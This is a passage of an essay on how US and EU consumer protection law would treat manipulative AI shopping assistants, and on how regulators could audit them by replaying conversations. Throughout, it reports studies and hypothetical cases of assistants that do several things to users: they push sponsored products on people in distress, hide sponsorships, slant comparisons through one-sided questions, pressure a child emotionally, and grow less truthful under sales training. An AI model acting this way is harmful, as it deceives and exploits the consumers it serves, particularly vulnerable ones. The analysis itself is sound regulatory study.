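Lawyers would disagree about how far she could rely on a shop's own assistant. She knows the assistant sells supplements, but like Mrs. Vokes's dance school, it answered as if it had assessed her.

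Adding "results may vary" would probably not protect the shop. In the Listerine case, the FTC decided that a promise of fewer colds was still deceptive despite routine statements that the mouthwash could not absolutely prevent them. A money-back guarantee is no defense either, though the agency may consider one when deciding whether to sue. The shop would be much safer if it had a trial showing the capsules helped forgetful people her age more than the alternatives did.

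### A pitch that follows a diagnosis

A man asks about reading glasses and mentions that his doctor has just diagnosed him with mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking ability less severe than dementia. The shop has instructed its assistant to bring up the capsules after news like this. The assistant sympathizes, then accurately describes the trial in healthy adults.

Deception is still the easiest charge to make, because the assistant doesn't say that nobody has tested the capsules on people with his condition. The trial comes up right after his diagnosis, so it sounds relevant to that condition. Mentioning the lack of testing would largely prevent that impression.

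If it does add this, the remaining question is whether the timing is unfair, and American lawyers would disagree about that, as they would in the widow's case. The shop could add that a memory product is relevant to a man with memory problems, and a regulator could reply that he might put off seeing a specialist while he waited for the capsules to work. A monthly charge is also harder to avoid for someone who may forget that he agreed to it.

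European law suits his case better. His condition is a mental infirmity under the UCPD's rule on vulnerable consumers, and a misfortune that the shop knew about. As with the widow, the shop's best argument is that one polite offer involves no pressure. Under the AI Act, his condition might count as a disability, but $39 a month is probably not significant harm unless he also delays treatment. Unlike the widow's bereavement, a diagnosis is health data, and EU data protection law generally requires explicit consent before a company uses such data for marketing.

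A shop may not need an instruction about timing. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told 12 models to promote sponsors, which were payday lenders, then had users describe their financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both old models, promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and ten models with downloadable weights did so in 95.8% of 1,000 trials. But every user was in distress, so the test can't show whether distress made the promotion more likely. To prove that the diagnosis triggered the pitch, a regulator would need a comparison with users who weren't in distress.

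### A companion that will be sad

In a children's app, the same assistant plays a fox called Pip. A ten-year-old is practicing for a spelling test, and Pip tells her he will be sad if she doesn't get the memory capsules.

Puffery is no defense, because Pip isn't praising the capsules. Under the target-audience rule, the FTC would consider how an ordinary ten-year-old would react, and some ten-year-olds may well believe that the fox will be sad. The agency could also call the practice unfair, because a child can't reasonably avoid pressure she doesn't recognize. The company's best answer is that her parents could refuse to pay, which is a good argument if they have to approve each purchase but a poor one if the app already has their card number.

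European law bans directly urging children to buy things. Pip's remark probably breaks this ban, even though he only described his feelings and never told her to buy anything, because buying the capsules is the only way he has given her to cheer him up. If a court disagreed, it could still treat the remark as an aggressive practice. The AI Act also protects her because of her age, but a regulator would have to show significant harm.

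Most 40-year-olds would find the same remark ridiculous, so the case depends on the user's age. An app with a talking fox and spelling practice is plainly aimed at children, so the company doesn't need her date of birth to know she is probably a child. If she were using her father's account on a general assistant, a regulator would have to rely on the company's age estimate or on clues in her messages, such as a mention of her teacher.

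### Only true statements

In the last conversation, the shop trained its assistant to increase sales revenue, and nobody told it to favor the shop's own brand. The assistant now describes the $39 capsules warmly and calls the $15 brand "a basic option," without mentioning that the ingredients are the same. A customer who chooses the expensive brand pays an extra $288 a year.

Real models can slant an answer this way while keeping it accurate. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to help users book flights and suggested that the models favor sponsored airlines. When users asked to book an unsponsored flight, the researchers found no false statements about either option. But when models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

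An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this on simulated shoppers choosing between two products, each with its own strength. One model asked the shopper a question, and another recommended a product without knowing which one had a sponsor. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not its rival's, the second model recommended the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40%.

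The memory shop's assistant could similarly ask whether a customer cares more about ease of swallowing or taste, and never ask about price. But when Li only told the model that the platform would benefit from a sale, the recommendations did not change. The test shows that a one-sided question can work, but it does not show that a model trained on sales would learn to ask one.

Such a model might also become less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers. Although they had told the models to stay truthful, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to up to 2.60% for one model, and from 0.91% to up to 1.43% for the other. For a shop with 100,000 conversations, even the smaller increase would mean about 320 more misleading pitches.

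If every statement is true, a deception case depends on what customers expect. In *Leonard Porter*, the FTC dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A regulator would likewise need evidence that the shop's customers expected an even-handed comparison. Customers would probably expect one if the assistant had promised to find "the right supplement for you," but perhaps not if it had introduced itself as a salesperson for the house brand.

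Lawyers would also disagree about unfairness, mainly because the customer could have compared the two labels. Maier and colleagues found that the ten models with downloadable weights recommended the expensive sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when first asked for a neutral comparison table. Customers may therefore be able to protect themselves easily, but they need a reason to ask for a comparison. In Europe, a regulator could call the missing comparison a misleading omission without proving that the injury was substantial.

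### When nobody planned it

Neither Section 5 nor the UCPD requires intent, so the shop could violate either even if nobody told its assistant to play down the rival. In their 2023 post, FTC staff raised concerns about companies that steer people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not."

Some states also bar defendants from blaming the AI. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under the Utah Code, the fact that generative AI "made the violative statement" is no defense to a violation of the state's consumer laws.

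These laws remove an excuse but do not make a company liable for everything its chatbot does. In California, a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused the harm, or that someone else shares the blame. The memory shop might blame the firm that supplied the model, and that firm might reply that the shop chose to reward sales.

The lack of a plan still helps the shop, because some penalties, such as Florida's, require a willful violation. But if the shop's sales reports show that customers almost never buy the cheaper brand, and it keeps training the assistant the same way, it will have trouble calling the result an accident. The FTC's staff also advised companies to monitor the actual effects of their AI tools after launch.

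### What the records can prove

A conversation log may be enough to prove what the assistant told the forgetful woman or the ten-year-old, but it is less useful when the problem is something the assistant left out.

Li demonstrates this with two simulated shoppers looking for headphones. One cares most about comfort, and the other about a feature the assistant never asks about. When the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, both truthfully answer comfort, and it recommends the more comfortable pair to both. The transcripts are identical, but the recommendation is right for only one shopper.

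In a sample of 20 one-sided conversations, a model acting as a judge rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answers, although five left the shopper noticeably worse off. It did flag that all 20 conversations omitted the main trade-off between the products. An inspector should therefore check which questions the assistant asked, as well as whether its advice followed from the answers.

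The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, would nearly settle the diagnosis case because it contains the instruction about timing. In the case of the undersold rival, the prompt might look harmless, so a regulator would need to know what the training rewarded and how the assistant behaved before that training. A customer can save a screenshot of her own chat, but she would usually need a lawsuit or an official investigation to get the other evidence.

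Profile data can show what the company knew, such as an estimate that the girl practicing her spelling was under 13, but it does not prove that the assistant used the information. An empty profile does not clear the company either, because users can reveal a vulnerability in the chat, as the man did with his diagnosis.

### Replaying a conversation

A regulator could use the mattress test here, replaying the same request with and without the sensitive fact. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with clues to users' wealth, using 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. On average, the models recommended a sponsored flight, at nearly twice the price, to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

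Suppose the memory shop has lost its old instructions. The regulator takes the conversation with the recently diagnosed man, stops just before the pitch, and has the assistant write its next reply 200 times. The regulator then replaces the diagnosis with a dentist's appointment and repeats the test. The assistant mentions the capsules in 120 of the 200 replies after the diagnosis (60%) and 80 of the 200 after the dentist's appointment (40%).

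A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two batches of replies would differ somewhat even if the diagnosis had no effect. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.096

The difference is 20 percentage points, give or take 9.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 replies in each batch, the same percentages would have a margin of error of about 30 points, and the regulator could not rule out that the diagnosis had no effect.

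The shop could still say that its assistant was responding to the subject of memory and not to an illness. To test this, the regulator could add a version in which a healthy man says he would like a better memory. If the assistant mentioned the capsules in 116 of 200 replies (58%), the shop's explanation would be plausible. If it mentioned them in only 84 (42%), the diagnosis would seem to matter.

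The test would show how the diagnosis affected one reply in one conversation. The regulator should repeat it with other customers' conversations before concluding that the shop has a general practice. It should also choose in advance which facts to vary. If it tested 20 facts that had no effect, at the usual 5% threshold, at least one would have about a 64% chance of appearing to matter.

The test also would not show that anyone bought the capsules because of the pitch or was worse off for it. It could miss a pitch that came several replies later, because once the assistant's first reply changes, the customer's recorded replies no longer match what the assistant said.

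A careless setup can ruin the test. When Maier and colleagues repeated Wu's study, they at first gave the model that classified the replies too little room to finish. They measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. After fixing this, they found a rate of 45% for GPT-4o, compared with about 71% in the original study. They suspected that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. A regulator should therefore order a company to preserve the exact version that customers used.

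The other conversations need different replays. To test "nothing will work better for you," the regulator would change the woman's age and symptoms. If the assistant recommended the same capsules every time, "for you" would mean very little. For the undersold rival, the regulator could leave the customer's details unchanged and swap the two brands' names and prices to see which product the assistant praises, or compare the assistant with the version from before its sales training.

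### Whether useful personalization would suffer

Companies may object that if courts consider each customer's situation, cautious sellers will stop adapting to anyone. That would be a loss, because customers who struggle with English benefit from simple words, and a man with memory problems may want short answers and a reminder of what he has ordered.

The restyled boast tests this objection well because it is personalization that does no obvious harm. None of the rules would prevent it. The football fan and the curt customer get the same price and product information, and the assistant does not use an illness or a loss to decide when to sell to them. A shop could safely let its assistant vary the style as long as the factual claims, warnings and prices stay the same.

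The objection is stronger when style is a clue to something sensitive. If the man with memory problems seems confused, the assistant may use short, repetitive sentences with him. These could help him understand the offer or wear down his resistance. The shop would have to check what the short version leaves out. If it drops the warning that nobody has tested the capsules on people with his condition, the assistant has changed what it tells him as well as its style.

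But banning any use of his diagnosis would be a mistake, because the assistant needs it to know that he should get that warning. Utah's rule for therapy chatbots is better in this respect, since it restricts using people's messages for advertising but does not stop a chatbot from using them to help.
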